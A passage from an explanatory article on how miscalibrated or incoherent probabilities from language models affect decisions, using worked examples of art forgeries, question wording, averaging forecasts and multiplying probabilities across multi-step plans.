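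With more than two possible outcomes, the same guarantee for every possible decision requires joint calibration, meaning that the whole list of probabilities must match the frequencies among items that received that list. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that this is usually infeasible, because the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They propose decision calibration, which requires only that a chosen set of decision-makers, such as everyone who chooses among a limited number of actions, be unable to distinguish the predictions from the actual outcomes. Adjusting predictions this way led to better decisions than existing methods did when classifying skin lesions and everyday photographs.

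The guarantee covers average payoffs, so it can hold even when an agent takes some certain losses. Suppose the two-clue model advises an art dealer. The dealer can pay $700 for a painting that is worth $1,000 if genuine and nothing if forged. A different firm charges $700 for a contract that pays $1,000 if the painting is forged. The dealer asks "is it not a forgery?" before buying a painting and "is it a forgery?" before buying a contract. At a 0.8 probability of "yes", either purchase has an expected profit of $100.

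| Pigment points to | Signature points to | Paintings | Dealer buys | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Forgery | 34 | contract | $8,200 |
| Forgery | Genuine | 16 | both | −$6,400 |
| Genuine | Forgery | 16 | neither | $0 |
| Genuine | Genuine | 34 | painting | $8,200 |

The dealer makes 100 purchases and earns $10,000, exactly the profit the probabilities implied. But on each of 16 paintings, the dealer spends $1,400 to receive a certain $1,000, even though neither seller is trying to exploit anyone. If the dealer had compared the model's two answers and skipped these paintings, the profit would have been $16,400. If the sellers could see the model's answers and offered deals only on those 16 paintings, the dealer would lose $6,400. Calibration guarantees only an average over all the deals, so it does not protect the dealer when an opponent chooses which deals to offer.

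In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat consistency across decisions as a requirement of rationality. When several decisions depend on the same event, a rational agent bases them all on the same probability, even if the payoffs differ.

### When averaging the two forms helps

Now suppose that an agent decides only whether to flag a painting as a forgery. It gains 1 for each forgery it flags and loses 1.5 for each genuine painting it flags. If p is its probability that the painting is a forgery, flagging is worthwhile when p − 1.5(1 − p) is positive, which means p must be above 0.6. If the agent instead loses 9 for each genuine painting it flags, the threshold is 0.9.

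| Probability used | Average gain, wrong flag costs 1.5 | Average gain, wrong flag costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a forgery?" alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of both forms | 0.29 | 0 |
| Average, then recalibrated | 0.29 | 0.14 |

When the penalty for a wrong flag is 1.5, an agent that uses one form flags the 50 paintings with a probability of 0.8. Forty are forgeries, so it gains 40 − 15 = 25, or 0.25 for each of the 100 paintings. If the agent averages the forms, paintings with conflicting clues get a probability of 0.5, so it flags only the 34 where both clues point to a forgery. Of these, 32 are forgeries, so it gains 32 − 3 = 29.

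When a correct flag gains 1 and a wrong flag loses 9, flagging a painting is worthwhile only if the probability that the flag is correct is above 0.9. The averaged forecast never goes above 0.8, so the agent flags nothing. Recalibrating the average against known outcomes raises the probability for those 34 paintings to 0.94, so the agent flags them. It gains 32 from the correct flags and loses 18 from the two wrong ones, for a net gain of 14.

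Averaging can also make a good forecast useless for a decision. The earlier model is always certain and right when asked "is it X?" but answers 0.5 whenever the question contains "not". Suppose X is true for half the items, a correct flag gains 1 and a wrong flag loses 9. An agent that uses only the first form gains 0.50 per item. Averaging turns its probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.75 and 0.25, so it never flags an item and gains nothing. The total squared error of the two answers still falls, as the projection theorem guarantees, from 0.25 to 0.125.

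Incorrect beliefs can also lead an agent to collect the wrong evidence. In the protein experiments described earlier, Filbry and colleagues had models choose their own measurements. The best measurement is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. That expectation depends on the current probabilities, so an early mistake can affect every later choice. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models without reasoning ended up assigning almost no probability to the correct animal.

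These results probably overstate the practical harm, because models were scored on the probability they gave the correct answer. On the protein task, newer models without reasoning often ranked the correct class first but gave it too much or too little probability. Those errors would have mattered less to someone who needed only the most likely class. Filbry and colleagues recommend that research agents keep an explicit record of their probabilities, which would help them stay coherent across conversations.

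### How wording can change a decision

When the penalty for a wrong flag is 1.5, the two-clue agent's decision on 32 of the 100 paintings depends on which form of the question it asks. Its average payoff is 0.25 per painting with either form, so the average doesn't reveal the problem. But for the owner of one of those 32 paintings, a single word in the question could change whether the painting is flagged or cleared.

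In general, the wording changes a decision if the threshold lies between s, the probability of the statement, and 1 − n, the probability implied by the answer to its negation. These two numbers differ by |s + n − 1|. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that the wording changes the decision therefore equals the negation error. On Li and colleagues' questions, that chance would be about 6% for Jev and 29% for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities.

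When the two wordings lead to different decisions near the threshold, the expected loss can be small. If a correct action gains b and a wrong one loses c, the threshold is t = c/(b + c), and acting when the true probability is q has an expected payoff of (b + c)(q − t). Because the decisions differ, t lies between the probabilities from the two wordings. If q does too, the expected loss from choosing wrongly is at most (b + c) times the gap between them. For a gap of 0.064 and payoffs of +1 and −1.5, this maximum is 0.16. The loss can be larger if both probabilities are too high or both are too low.

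The cost also rises if someone can choose the wording after seeing the answers. Suppose an employee wants as many paintings flagged as possible, tries both forms, and reports whichever answer gives the higher probability of forgery. The agent will flag 66 paintings at a reported probability of 0.8, but only 48 of them, or 73%, are forgeries, so the reported answers are miscalibrated even though each form is still calibrated by itself. The agent gains 0.21 per painting instead of the 0.33 it expected.

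### Adding and multiplying probabilities

Agents often combine their own probabilities. Adding them is fairly safe if they are calibrated, even if they are incoherent. The two-clue model gives 50 paintings a probability of 0.8 and 50 a probability of 0.2, so its probabilities sum to 50, the actual number of forgeries. Independent random errors also partly cancel in a sum, but a consistent bias grows with every term. For example, Jev gave an average probability of 0.209 to labels that applied only 4.1% of the time. With 28 possible labels, that would imply 5.9 labels per text, when only about 1.1 apply.

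Multiplying probabilities can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose each step of a plan has an 85% chance of success if the previous steps succeeded, but the agent puts it at 90%. For a five-step plan, the agent calculates a 59% chance of success when the true figure is 44%. For a ten-step plan, it calculates 35% when the true figure is 20%.

Dragonevskiy gives a limit for chains of logical inference, extending an older result by Ernest Adams. Let q₀ be the probability of the starting claim and qₙ that of the conclusion after n steps. Each step uses up to m additional premises, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the agent's probabilities may violate the rule for a single step by up to δ. Then

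$$1-q_n \;\le\; (1-q_0) + n(m\varepsilon+\delta).$$

Suppose the agent starts at 0.99 and takes ten steps, each adding one premise with a probability of at least 0.98 and a violation of at most 0.01. The conclusion's probability could then be as low as 0.69. It could be higher, since the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

A product of probabilities can be wrong even if every factor is calibrated. Suppose 100 projects must each pass two stages. A model gives 50 strong projects a 0.8 chance of passing the first stage and 50 weak ones a 0.2 chance. It gives every project a 0.7 chance of passing the second stage if it passes the first.

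| | Pass the first stage | Then pass the second | Product of the model's probabilities | Share that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong projects | 40 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 50 weak projects | 10 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Both sets of probabilities are calibrated. Of the 50 projects that pass the first stage, 35 pass the second, which is exactly 70%. But the model doesn't distinguish strong projects from weak ones at the second stage, so multiplying its probabilities for the two stages gives the wrong chance of passing both for each group. An agent that funds projects with at least a 60% chance of passing both stages would reject all 100, although 64% of the strong ones would pass both stages.

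The agent could discover the problem by also prompting the model directly for the probability that a project will pass both stages. If that probability were 0.64 for the strong projects, the agent would see the conflict with 0.56 before any project had finished. It would still need outcomes, or other evidence, to know which number to trust.
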